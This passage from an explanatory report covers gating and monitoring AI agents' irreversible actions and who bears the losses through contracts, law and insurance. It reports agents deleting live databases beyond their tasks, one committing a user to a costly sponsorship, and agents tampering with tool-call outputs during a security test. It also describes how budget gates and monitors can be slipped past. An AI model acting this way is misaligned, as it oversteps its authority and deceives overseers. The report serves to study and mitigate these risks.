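The model includes such warning signs. Monitors can detect a hidden switch from normal to harmful behaviour, and one version lets the hazard differ after the switch. Suppose the hazard then rises to 0.1 per hour and the agent would run for another ten hours. The probability of a catastrophic commit in that time is 63%, falling to about 10% if a monitor shuts the agent down after one hour. Nagaraj and Lee exclude this reduction by assuming that control affects neither the hazard nor the switch, but an agent that has been shut down can't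 commit anything. Their argument still applies to the remaining 10%, and to cases in which the commit is itself the first sign of trouble.

There is usually also a moment between the agent's request and its execution, because software has to carry out the request. Nagaraj and Lee's monitors can observe attempted actions before they reach a gate. If the software waits for the monitor's response, the action cannot commit before the response arrives. Their definitions count this arrangement as a confirmation step, and therefore as prevention, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. Their result applies to an alert that runs alongside the agent, but not to a gate that every action must pass.

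Chen provides some evidence from live agents, with three models working on two database tasks through a gate that refuses actions whose risk charge exceeds a budget. In all 30 runs with a budget of 500, the gate prevented the loss that occurred without it, which was $1,350 on one task and $700 on the other. One task involved a table that was still in use. With a budget of 6,500, the two GPT models each dropped it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The probability of an irreversible action therefore depended on a control that operated during the run. The low-budget result is unsurprising, because each harmful action had a risk charge above 500. The gate could enforce its decisions only because the models had no database credentials of their own, an arrangement that Nagaraj and Lee would also recommend.

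Their model is more useful for deciding how long a delay should be. The delay has to exceed the time needed to detect a problem plus the time needed to react. They estimate the average detection time as

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) / D)

where Δ is the interval between readings, α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and D measures how much each reading reveals. One of their examples is a trading agent with a reading every 0.1 seconds, α = 0.001 and D = 0.2. Detection then takes about 3.5 seconds on average, because the monitor needs some 35 readings to be confident. A one-second hold on orders would rarely be enough. For deletions that a person has to notice, the relevant time may be a weekend.

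### Refusal and safe defaults

The simplest refusal is to block an action and do nothing else. A safe default is a less powerful action that runs in place of the blocked one, so that some of the work survives. Chen assigns one to each class of action that needs a charge:

| What the agent requests | What runs instead |
|---|---|
| Overwriting data that someone can recover | The system calculates and records the changes without applying them |
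| Destroying data | The system logs the proposed operation |
| Moving money above the cap | The system drafts the payment for a person to approve |
| Binding a third party | The system passes the request to a designated person, and the agent pauses |

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a companion paper by the same author, defines the safe default as the action that keeps the agent's intent while committing the least to the outside world. For example, the safe default for a trade is a simulated trade. The deployer has to fix these defaults beforehand because the risk charge is the difference in risk between the action and its default. Anyone who could pick the default afterwards could lower the charge by choosing a risky one.

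Chen's system decides between the action and its default in three steps:

1. *Quote.* The system translates the agent's proposal into a standard form, finds the safe default and estimates the risk charge, with a margin for error. Nothing has happened yet.
2. *Bind.* If the charge fits the remaining budget, the system sets that amount aside and issues a token for this one action. Otherwise it chooses the default or asks a person.
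3. *Commit.* A separate program carries out the action if the token is valid. A change in the action, the rules or the relevant data since the quote makes the token invalid, and the system has to quote again or run the default.

In one of the test contracts, the total charge for a customer's refunds within a set period is 1.5 times their combined amount above $50. With a budget of 1,000, a $500 refund uses 675 and leaves 325. A further $100 refund to the same customer in that period uses 150 and leaves 175. A third refund of $200 would use 300, which is more than remains, so the system drafts it for approval. The budget doesn't recover when a refund turns out to be correct, so a busy agent eventually stops even if it makes no mistakes.

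The companion paper proves that the total risk of the executed actions stays within the budget, with a chosen probability, provided the charges are high enough. In one of Chen's stress tests, the agent sends a command to drop a table through a general-purpose database tool. An early version of the rules treated this as an ordinary external request and charged 230 instead of 1,000, so the command ran on a budget of 500. In another test, ten $50 coupons got past a cap that would have stopped one $500 refund. Revised rules fixed both problems, but they total refunds separately for each customer. The system also offers no protection if the agent finds credentials elsewhere, as an agent did at PocketOS, so it needs credential isolation.

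### How much budget an agent needs

Chen measures how much authority a budget releases, meaning the share of the agent's consequential actions that run, with more weight on powerful ones in most settings. The budget needed to release half of the authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 across four settings:

| Setting | Budget for half the authority | Average budget to run everything | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
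| Simulated customer refunds | 289 | 520 | 0.56 |
| Recorded retail service tasks | 576 | 400 | 1.44 |
| Recorded airline service tasks | 1,014 | 1,032 | 0.98 |
| Database changes | 6,457 | 9,602 | 0.67 |

The highest figure is 22 times the lowest, largely because dropping a database table carries a charge of about 6,400 by itself. Dividing each figure by the average budget needed to run everything reduces the difference to a factor of 2.6. Most of the spread therefore reflects the size of the charges Chen assigned, and a deployer with different loss estimates would get different budgets. The evidence is also thin in places, with only five scenarios for refunds and 30 recorded runs each for retail and airline tasks. One passage puts the database figure above 8,000, but the paper also reports that a budget of 8,000 released 55% of the authority, which fits the lower number.

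An agent given half of the authority can still cause nearly as much loss as one with no gate. In the database setting, runs with a budget of 6,250 had no destructive actions and an average loss of $227. At 6,500, 53% of runs included a destructive action and the average loss rose to $947, close to the average of about $1,075 without a gate. Deployers should look for such jumps before setting a budget, because a small increase can allow the most dangerous action.

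### When the refused action was needed

Refusing an action can also lose money. A customer who doesn't get a legitimate refund may leave, and an invoice that waits as a draft may incur a late fee. Chen includes a charge for wrongful denial in the refund simulation, because a gate that blocked everything would otherwise get the best score. The average loss was still lowest at the smallest budgets, where it was $13, and it rose to $302 when every action ran. In the simulation, denying a good request evidently cost much less than granting a bad one. A shop that depends on repeat customers might lose more by denying good requests.

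Refusals can also create more work. After the first denial, agents in the live experiment made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further proposals per run, depending on the model and task. When the system passed refused table deletions to a person, each run produced an average of 1.8 to 3.0 requests. A reviewer who has to turn down the same deletion three times may eventually approve it.

Doing nothing is sometimes more dangerous than acting. The earlier threshold for blocking, B/(B + L), still applies, with B as the cost of doing nothing. Suppose an agent detects an intruder and asks to shut down a server. If a needless shutdown costs $5,000 and leaving the intruder connected costs $20,000, the deployer should block the request only when the chance that the shutdown is a mistake exceeds 80%. Holding the request as a draft at three in the morning, when no one is awake to approve it, has the same effect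 as blocking it. A better default here is a temporary version of the requested action, such as cutting off outside access for ten minutes while the system calls an engineer.

A refusal partway through a task can cause a loss too. If the budget runs out after 600 of 1,000 records have moved to a new format, both the old and the new software may be unable to read the whole database. The deployer can avoid this by having the system quote for the entire migration before it starts.

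## Who is liable once the loss has happened

Whoever suffers a loss from an agent's harmful action bears it unless they have a claim against someone else. In the PocketOS case, the rental firms could seek compensation from PocketOS, whose software had failed them. PocketOS could seek it from Cursor, which supplied the agent, and from Railway, which carried out the deletion. Cursor could seek it from Anthropic, which developed the model. Each claim's success depends on the contract between the two parties and, where the contract does not exclude it, on the general law of negligence and defective products.

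### Following the loss through the contracts

Business contracts for AI services usually leave most of a loss with the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, neither party owes the other anything for indirect losses, which include lost profits, revenue and data. Liability for other losses is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both limits apply even to claims for negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law permits. They don't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover the other party's costs when an outsider sues. But Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, so it doesn't help a customer whose agent has deleted somebody else's data.

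OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 had the same 12-month cap. They excluded indirect losses, including lost profits, but did not mention lost data. They made exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI has since replaced that version. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a similar exclusion from the version dated 1 January 2026, and its machine-written summary gives the same 12-month cap.

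The table shows how much these limits matter in a hypothetical case. An agent at a booking software firm deletes records, which costs the firm's 20 customers $3,000 each, or $60,000 in total. Each customer pays the firm $1,500 a year, and the firm pays $2,400 a year for the agent. The table assumes every claimant can prove its case and treats the agent's provider and the model developer as one party.

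| Contract terms | Customers bear | Deployer bears | Provider and developer bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| The provider's liability stops at a year's fees | $0 | $57,600 | $2,400 |
| The deployer's liability to its customers does too | $30,000 | $27,600 | $2,400 |
| The provider also excludes lost data and profits | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

The model developer's own liability cap hardly matters here. An agent provider may pay the developer millions of dollars a year, but it can pass on only what it has had to pay out for the loss, which is at most $2,400. If the developer could have prevented the deletion for $10,000, liability would have given it little reason to do so, even though the precaution would have saved $60,000.

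There is a reasonable case for capping the supplier's liability. A supplier that charges everyone the same price cannot tell whose database is worth $2,000 and whose is worth $250,000. If it were liable for all losses in full, customers with little at stake would pay for the risks of those with much more. Customers also know what their data is worth and can keep a separate backup. The case for caps is good for losses that a backup would prevent, but much weaker for losses caused by faults in the agent that only the supplier can correct.

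Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in technology contracts generally, which tend to exclude losses such as a database deleted by a coding agent. The law firm suggests that customers making large purchases negotiate higher liability caps, wider indemnities and access to the agent's logs, but acknowledges that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not get these terms.

Contracts generally bind only the parties to them. A stranger whose private file an agent has published never agreed to a liability cap and may be able to sue the deployer for the full loss, while the deployer's claim against its supplier remains limited. If the stranger sues the model developer instead, the deployer may still have to pay. OpenAI's May 2025 terms required a customer that built an application on its models to cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs if an outsider sued over that application,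 and the 12-month cap did not apply to this obligation. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* found that many model providers impose similar one-way indemnities on companies that build shopping agents.

### When a supplier pays by choice

A supplier can compensate a customer even when the contract doesn't require it. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, the company's chief executive publicly promised him a refund. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that the refund depended entirely on the chief executive's goodwill.

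A refund returns the price of the service, which may have little to do with the size of the loss. Lemkin got his data back, so a refund may have been reasonable. But if a customer who pays $200 a month permanently loses data worth $29,200, a month's refund would cover less than 1% of the loss. Vendors are also likely to show more goodwill to customers who can attract attention, as Lemkin and Crane both did. Deployers have no right to this goodwill, so they can't count on it when calculating what they would recover.

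A customer who doesn't want to rely on goodwill for compensation needs evidence, but Hua and colleagues warn that the company facing the claim may hold the logs and that the agent may have tampered with them. They cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. Those agents were trying to break into systems during a cybersecurity test, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often an agent that processes invoices would do the same. It is still a good reason for a deployer to keep its own copy of the logs where the agent cannot change it.

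### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

When no contract settles the matter, the injured party can try to show that somebody was negligent. A well-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was away, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the missing precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. Under this test, now called the Hand formula, omitting the precaution is negligent when

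B < PL

If the precaution would only have made the harm less likely, P should be the reduction in probability and not the whole of it.

This comparison is the same as the break-even rule for a check, except that L includes losses to other people. A deployer that looks only at its own costs has no reason to count a loss that falls on its customers, unless a negligence rule makes it pay for that loss when it skips a worthwhile check.

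For example, suppose the $29,200 at stake in the DataSync migration belonged to a customer. Reviewing the migration would have cost $80 and averted up to about $4,900 of expected loss, so skipping the review would have been negligent. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions would have averted up to about $670 of expected loss, so skipping the review would still have been negligent.

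Courts rarely have numbers this precise, and the probability that an agent will cause a particular loss is especially uncertain. Courts also have to decide what the defendant should have foreseen. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that the user and the developer may both be unable to predict the exact steps an agent will take. Some scholars reply that failures of this general kind are foreseeable even when the details are not. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty to take care, but argues that it doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

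Blame is hard to divide when several parties could each have prevented the loss cheaply. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an agent will delete a customer's $60,000 database, an expected loss of $600. The hosting company could prevent the loss by delaying deletions, at a cost of $20 per customer, or the deployer could prevent it by keeping a separate backup for $300. If neither acts, both are negligent under the Hand formula, because each precaution costs less than the expected loss, and a court has to apportion the damages between them. If the host adds the delay, the backup no longer prevents any of this loss, so the deployer isn't negligent for omitting it. The cheapest outcome is for the host alone to act, but a deployer that doesn't know whether the host has acted may buy the backup anyway.

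The formula can also count against the claimant. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner sought compensation but could recover less because its employee was absent. PocketOS might face the same argument because it kept its only recent backups where one request could delete them.

Even a negligent supplier may not have to pay for a financial loss. A deployer that uses a model through another company's product may have no contract with the model's developer, and so no contractual cap on the damages it can claim. However, many US courts reject negligence claims between parties with no contract when the loss is purely financial, as lost bookings or a mistaken payment may well be.

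### Strict liability and how often the agent runs

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Both strict liability and negligence can give a deployer reason to add a worthwhile check, but they have different effects on how much the deployer uses the agent.

Suppose each run of an agent causes an expected loss of $10 to other people. A check that costs $2 per run would reduce this to $4. The check is required under the Hand formula because it saves $6 for $2. Each rule then has the following effect:

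| Rule | Does the deployer add the check? | Deployer's cost per run | Which tasks it gives the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | $0 | Any with a positive value |
| Negligence | Yes | $2 | Those worth more than $2 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $6 | Those worth more than $6 |

Under negligence, a deployer that has added the check owes nothing for the remaining $4 of expected loss on each task. If it has 1,000 tasks worth $5 each, it will run them all and gain $3,000, while other people lose $4,000. Under strict liability, it would not run them. Shavell made this argument about activity levels in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It applies especially well to agents because running one a thousand more times costs so little.

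Strict liability also encourages care that a court would find hard to assess. A deployer might satisfy a negligence rule by showing that a person approved each dangerous command, even if that person approved nearly everything. A strictly liable deployer pays for the losses caused by commands the reviewer should have stopped, so it has reason to find out how many dangerous commands the reviewer catches.

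However, if the deployer always pays, its customers have less reason to keep their own backups, although reducing damages when the victim was careless can correct much of this. Strict liability can also discourage useful work. If a $5 task also brings $3 of benefit to people who don't pay for it, running it is worthwhile overall, but a strictly liable deployer would still decline.

### Liability compared with safety rules

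Negligence and strict liability both rely on the threat of having to pay after the harm. A regulator can instead require precautions beforehand. Shavell's 1984 paper compares liability with regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

A deployer usually knows more than a regulator about its agent's permissions, the value of its data and the state of its backups. This favours liability, since the deployer can choose precautions that fit its own systems. But the deployer may know less than the developer about the model's behaviour. A developer can study failures across many customers, while a deployer with a few hundred runs may never have seen one. Liability would make the best use of the developer's knowledge if the developer bore it, but in the booking example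 the developer bore at most $2,400 of a $60,000 loss.

The case for regulation is stronger when whoever causes a loss may be unable to pay for it. Liability caps strengthen that case in a similar way, even when the supplier has plenty of money. If a company worth billions can owe a customer no more than $2,400, that customer's claim gives it about as much reason to take care as it would give a company with only $2,400.

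Suits are unlikely when an agent's mistakes are small and spread across many people. If it wrongly charges 1,000 customers $20 each, few will bring a claim, although the total is $20,000. Contracts can discourage claims further. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, require arbitration and waive class actions as far as the law allows. Victims of a data leak may also never learn which company's agent was responsible. If a $45 review averts $100 of expected loss to customers but only 30% of losses lead to a successful claim, the review saves the deployer only $30 in damages. The deployer will skip it unless something else, such as a regulation or concern for its reputation, gives it a reason to pay the other $15.

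Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, as in Shavell's restaurant example, but this may not be true for some rules about agents. A regulator could send a single request to a test account, perhaps for $50, to check whether a hosting company delays deletions. If 1% of hosting companies have a destructive deletion each year and each dispute costs $30,000 to resolve, liability costs an average of $300 per company per year. These figures are illustrative, but disputes about AI systems are likely to need expensive experts, and automated tests are unusually cheap.

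Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is generally sufficient by itself and that society should use both. For agents, the factors favour regulation for a few precautions that are easy to test and useful almost everywhere, such as a delay on permanent deletion. They favour liability for choices that depend on the deployment, such as which payments need a person's approval.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

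The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault. It applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Its definition of a product includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on another firm's agent and presents itself as the maker. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

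An agent on the market before that date stays under the earlier 1985 directive, which left it uncertain whether software counted as a "product". A later update can bring the agent under the new rules if it substantially modifies the agent. A change is generally substantial if the maker did not foresee it in its risk assessment, it alters the product's performance or purpose, and it creates or increases a hazard. Giving a chatbot the power to delete files would probably qualify, but a small improvement to its answers would not.

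Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive excludes data used for professional purposes. For agents' mistakes, this produces roughly the following results, assuming that the agent was defective:

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a person's only copy of family photos | Yes, for material losses such as the cost of recovery |
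| Deletes photos that the owner can restore at no cost | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Deletes a freelancer's contact list, used for both clients and friends | No, because the list has a professional use |
| Sends a person's money to the wrong account | Not for the financial loss alone |
| Publishes a private file | Not for the disclosure alone, but data protection law may allow a claim |

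Neither PocketOS nor its customers could therefore have claimed compensation under the Directive. It covers few of the irreversible actions that business agents take, and even when it covers a loss, as with the family photos, compensation for distress depends on national law.

A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes under the Directive to individuals who qualify. This matters because OpenAI's consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, exclude lost data and cap total liability. A manufacturer also remains liable when a third party contributes to the damage by exploiting a weakness in the product. The same should apply when an attacker plants instructions on a web page, if the agent's failure to resist them makes it defective. But a court may reduce the damages if the victim was also at fault, for example by failing to install a safety update.

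The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When a case is too technical to prove in the usual way, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can contest each of these presumptions.

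A manufacturer is liable without fault only if the agent is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Nobody yet knows how often the public should expect an agent to delete the wrong file. Under the Directive, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts may ask whether a reasonable safeguard was missing, which would bring the test close to negligence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence.

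In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help claimants, including companies, who had to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company that loses its database to an agent therefore depends on its contracts and on ordinary national liability law.

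### US law on agents' mistakes

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue, as a complete defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or show that someone else was partly at fault. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a special statute when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

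Yao notes that AB 316 doesn't determine how to divide a loss between user and developer, and proposes using the record of the interaction to decide. If the user controlled each step, the ordinary rules on defective tools and inadequate warnings would apply. If the user set a goal and the agent chose the means, courts could borrow from the law on independent contractors, which considers who controlled the work. If the agent departed from anything the user had approved, the closest comparison would be an employee who abandons the job for a private errand, and more of the liability would move to the developer. The PocketOS deletion probably belongs in this last group, because nobody had asked the agent to touch the live system. This is a scholar's proposal, and courts have not adopted it as a general rule.

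Section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 US states have enacted, lets an individual reverse an error they made when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A contract cannot take this right away.

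Suppose a customer wants one mug but types 100 into a shop's ordering bot, which charges the card without asking for confirmation. The customer can cancel the purchase under section 10(2). This right would not apply if the bot had shown the quantity and asked the customer to confirm it, so the shop has a reason to add a simple confirmation step before charging the card.

The law is less clear when the customer's own agent orders the 100 mugs. Stern and Greenwood believe the customer could reverse the purchase if the agent's provider offered no way to correct it. The statute's wording doesn't fit this case easily, because the customer made no error and the agent didn't belong to the shop. The statute also protects only individuals, so a company whose purchasing agent ordered too much could not use it.

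The customer might then rely on the general law of mistake. As Stern and Greenwood summarise it, the mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and have a material effect on the customer, who must not have accepted the risk. The seller must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A shop may have reason to suspect an error in an order for 100 mugs from a private address, but probably not in an order for two. It is also uncertain whether people accept the risk of such mistakes simply by using an agent they know to be unreliable.

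None of these rules easily settles who is liable when an agent negotiates with a person. Yao describes the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent told a Swiss businessman that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Section 10(2) would not help Heyneman, because the businessman was not an electronic agent. Heyneman could argue that he had never authorised a sponsorship, but the businessman could reply that Heyneman had put the agent in charge of the negotiations. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

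## Insurance and deposits that pay for losses

Most contracts for AI services leave the customer to bear any losses, so a deployer that couldn't afford a loss has to arrange for the money beforehand. It can buy insurance, paying an insurer a fixed premium to take on an uncertain loss. Or the company that provides the agent can set aside a deposit to pay anyone the agent harms.

### From an uncertain loss to a premium

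An insurance policy has a trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer pays. The customer pays the first part of each loss (the deductible), and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Under some policies, the customer also pays a percentage of the loss above the deductible (coinsurance).

Xu and colleagues assume a deductible of 5% of the exposed asset, up to $2,000, and a limit of 80% of the asset. For their average coding customer, with $35,000 exposed, the deductible is $1,750 and the limit is $28,000. If an agent destroys data worth $29,200, the insurer pays $27,450, or $21,960 with 20% coinsurance. If it destroys the full $35,000, the insurer pays $28,000 and the customer bears $7,000.

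Policy limits reduce expected claims most where a few losses are very large. In the same researchers' scenarios, a $2,000 deductible and a $500,000 limit reduce the expected claim for a run of financial work from $75,200 to $33,800, but for a coding run only from $2,900 to $2,700. The financial policy becomes much cheaper because the customer bears any loss above $500,000, which is the part most likely to bankrupt the customer.

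The premium for the DataSync migration starts from the expected loss of $6,453 calculated earlier. Xu and colleagues add a charge based on the run's CVaR95, which they put at $18,327:

1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324

- The first term, $6,776, pays for the average claim plus 5% for the insurer's costs and profit.
- The second term, $5,498, pays for the capital the insurer needs in case claims are much worse than average.
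- The last $50 pays for administration.

This premium is 42% of the $29,200 at stake, and hardly anyone would pay it when an $80 review is available. Correcting the CVaR95 figure to $29,200, the minimum found earlier, would raise the premium to about $15,600.

But the second term is calculated for each run as if the insurer had no other customers. If an insurer covered 1,000 such runs and they failed independently, claims would average $6,453 per run, or about $7,240 in the worst 5% of outcomes. The insurer would need to hold about $790 extra per run, and would charge less than that for holding it. A charge of several thousand dollars makes sense only if many runs could fail together.

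### What business policies covered in 2026

A commercial general liability policy pays when outsiders claim for bodily injury, property damage or certain other harms, such as defamation. Older policies rarely mention AI, so they may cover it by default, which insurers call "silent AI" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three forms that remove some of this cover. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes them as follows:

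| Form | Claims it excludes when they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Insurers can choose whether to use these forms, as Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing makes the wording available but doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies.

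Some exclusions would rule out almost any claim involving AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer WR Berkley proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in products that merely incorporate it. This wording would exclude losses from an agent deleting a database, and it might also exclude a claim over an ordinary software fault if an AI tool had written part of the program.

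The general liability exclusions may reduce coverage for deleted data less than their number suggests, because standard policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property and so generally would not have covered the deletion as property damage anyway. A company that deploys agents depends more on cyber insurance and on errors and omissions insurance, which covers failures in professional services. Jones Day says many AI losses still fall within traditional policies, though this coverage may disappear at the next renewal.

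Other insurers explicitly cover AI but set a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* lists sublimits among the ways insurers are narrowing AI cover. If a $5 million cyber policy has a $250,000 sublimit for AI and an agent's deletion causes a $1 million loss, the insurer pays at most $250,000, so the $5 million limit is a poor guide to how well the policy covers agents.

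Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, and the reinsurer Munich Re are among the companies that sell policies written specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, describes this market as small. Some of these policies pay when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. They suit a company whose fraud detector becomes less accurate, but may not help one whose agent performs as well as usual overall and makes one disastrous decision.

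Bloomberg Law also warns that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A deployer with the first kind of policy could lose coverage when its coding tool switches to a new model. Few deployers could explain a language model well enough to be sure that the second kind would cover them.

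### When the agent's credentials were valid

A cyber policy typically pays after a security failure, such as an intruder getting into a network. At PocketOS, the company's own agent sent the request with a genuine access token, and Railway's API accepted it. An insurer could therefore argue that no security failure had triggered the policy.

PocketOS could reply that it had created the token for managing web domains and had never authorised anyone to delete data with it. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on how the policy defines unauthorised access, particularly whether the definition covers insiders who exceed their instructions. A policy that also covers accidental deletion or system failure would make the argument unnecessary, so a deployer should look for that wording before buying.

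Prompt injection fits a cyber policy better because an outsider causes the harm. But Xu and colleagues recommend that agent insurance exclude prompt injection unless the customer has followed specified controls. A deployer might then have one policy for attacks and another for the agent's own mistakes. If nobody can establish whether text on a web page influenced the agent, each insurer may argue that the other should pay.

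A deployer can also lose its cover because of what it told the insurer. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, says in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) that underwriters now ask for evaluation results and descriptions of human review. If those answers become part of the policy, an insurer may treat them as guarantees and deny a claim when they turn out to be wrong. For example, a company might state that a person approves every change to its live systems, and later let its developers switch to automatic approval. It is safer to describe only the checks that the agent's logs can prove.

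Coverage can also depend on timing, because errors and omissions policies usually cover claims that people bring during the policy period and may exclude conduct before a set date. If an agent corrupts records in March and customers discover it the following year, a deployer that has since changed insurers may have no coverage under either policy.

### Charging each customer for its own risk

Xu and colleagues tested how closely different premiums matched the expected losses of 25,000 simulated runs. A single premium for every customer was off by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 for a premium based on the customer, the task and the agent's trace.

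Most of the flat price's error comes from charging very different kinds of work the same amount. The researchers' scenarios give these expected losses per run, with an average of about $19,900:

| Kind of work | Expected loss | Overcharge at a flat price of $19,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | $75,200 | −$55,300 |
| Coding | $2,900 | $17,000 |
| Web and support | $1,300 | $18,600 |
| Documents | $300 | $19,600 |

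An insurer could remove most of these overcharges without examining any traces by asking what the agent is used for, much as insurers already ask businesses what they do. Xu and colleagues found that a price based on customer and task did better than the flat price, so the traces account for only part of the fall from $17,700 to $569.

The researchers also priced 1,000 recorded runs of real coding agents. They set the prices without data from one type of customer, then tested them on that type. The error was 93% lower than with a flat price for coding customers and 69% lower for financial customers, though the financial group had only 41 runs. The researchers had again assigned the loss amounts themselves, so the test shows that the prices can reproduce the researchers' rules for a new type of customer, but not that they would match actual claims.

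A flat price can also drive away the customers an insurer most wants, a problem called adverse selection. A customer whose document work has an expected loss of $300 won't pay $19,900 to insure it. When low-risk customers leave, the average loss among those who remain rises, and the insurer has to raise its price. As this repeated in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, financial customers made up a growing share of the pool, and the price approached the cost of insuring them. This result follows from the very unequal losses in the table, but adverse selection is a danger whenever customers know more about their risk than the insurer does.

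### Collecting enough to pay the claims

An insurer that prices accurately may still be unable to pay claims. Premiums equal to expected losses cover claims only if the claims are no higher than expected. Xu and colleagues therefore simulated many portfolios of customers and measured the share of portfolios in which premiums covered all claims and administrative costs. They call this share solvency, which doesn't count other capital or reinsurance.

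They compared their own formula, which charges for tail losses, with one modelled on a scheme in which a deposit from the agent's provider reduces the premium. λ is the size of the loading, the extra charge above the basic premium.

| λ | Solvency with the deposit-based formula | Solvency with the tail charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 23.8% |
| 1.0 | 4.5% | 79.8% |

The tail charge made a large difference, but even at the highest loading, premiums fell short in about one portfolio in five. Higher premiums also deterred customers. At λ = 0.3, only 14.8% bought insurance with the tail charge, compared with 31.1% under the cheaper formula. Adjusting how the agents' actions were scored raised solvency to about 43% at that loading, but even fewer customers bought insurance.

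The comparison puts the deposit-based formula at a disadvantage because it counts only premiums toward solvency. For DataSync, that formula gives a premium of about $3,732, less than the expected loss of $6,453. The insurer would lose money at that price if it paid every claim itself, but not if the provider's deposit covered enough of each loss. Real insurers also hold capital, so the 79.8% is not the chance that a real insurer would survive.

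### One faulty update, many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $20,000 in a year. It expects 100 claims totaling $2 million and will rarely pay more than about $2.6 million.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and there is a 1% chance of an update that makes every agent cause a $20,000 loss. The expected cost is still $2 million, but the actual cost is either nothing or $200 million. Signing up more customers doesn't help, because the largest possible loss grows as fast as the premiums.

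Xu and colleagues prove this more generally. If a shared failure has probability q and raises the average claim from μ₀ to μ₁, then as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

In the example, the standard deviation of the average claim is about $20 when losses are independent and $1,990 when they are shared. If an insurer has many customers and holds clearly less than μ₁ ($20,000 here) per customer, it will fail with a probability of about q or more.

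According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. A failure in a widely used model would be harder to cover because it could lead to thousands of claims at once. Xu and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of a failure that costs each of a million customers $50,000. The expected loss is $500 million, but if the failure happens, the losses total $50 billion.

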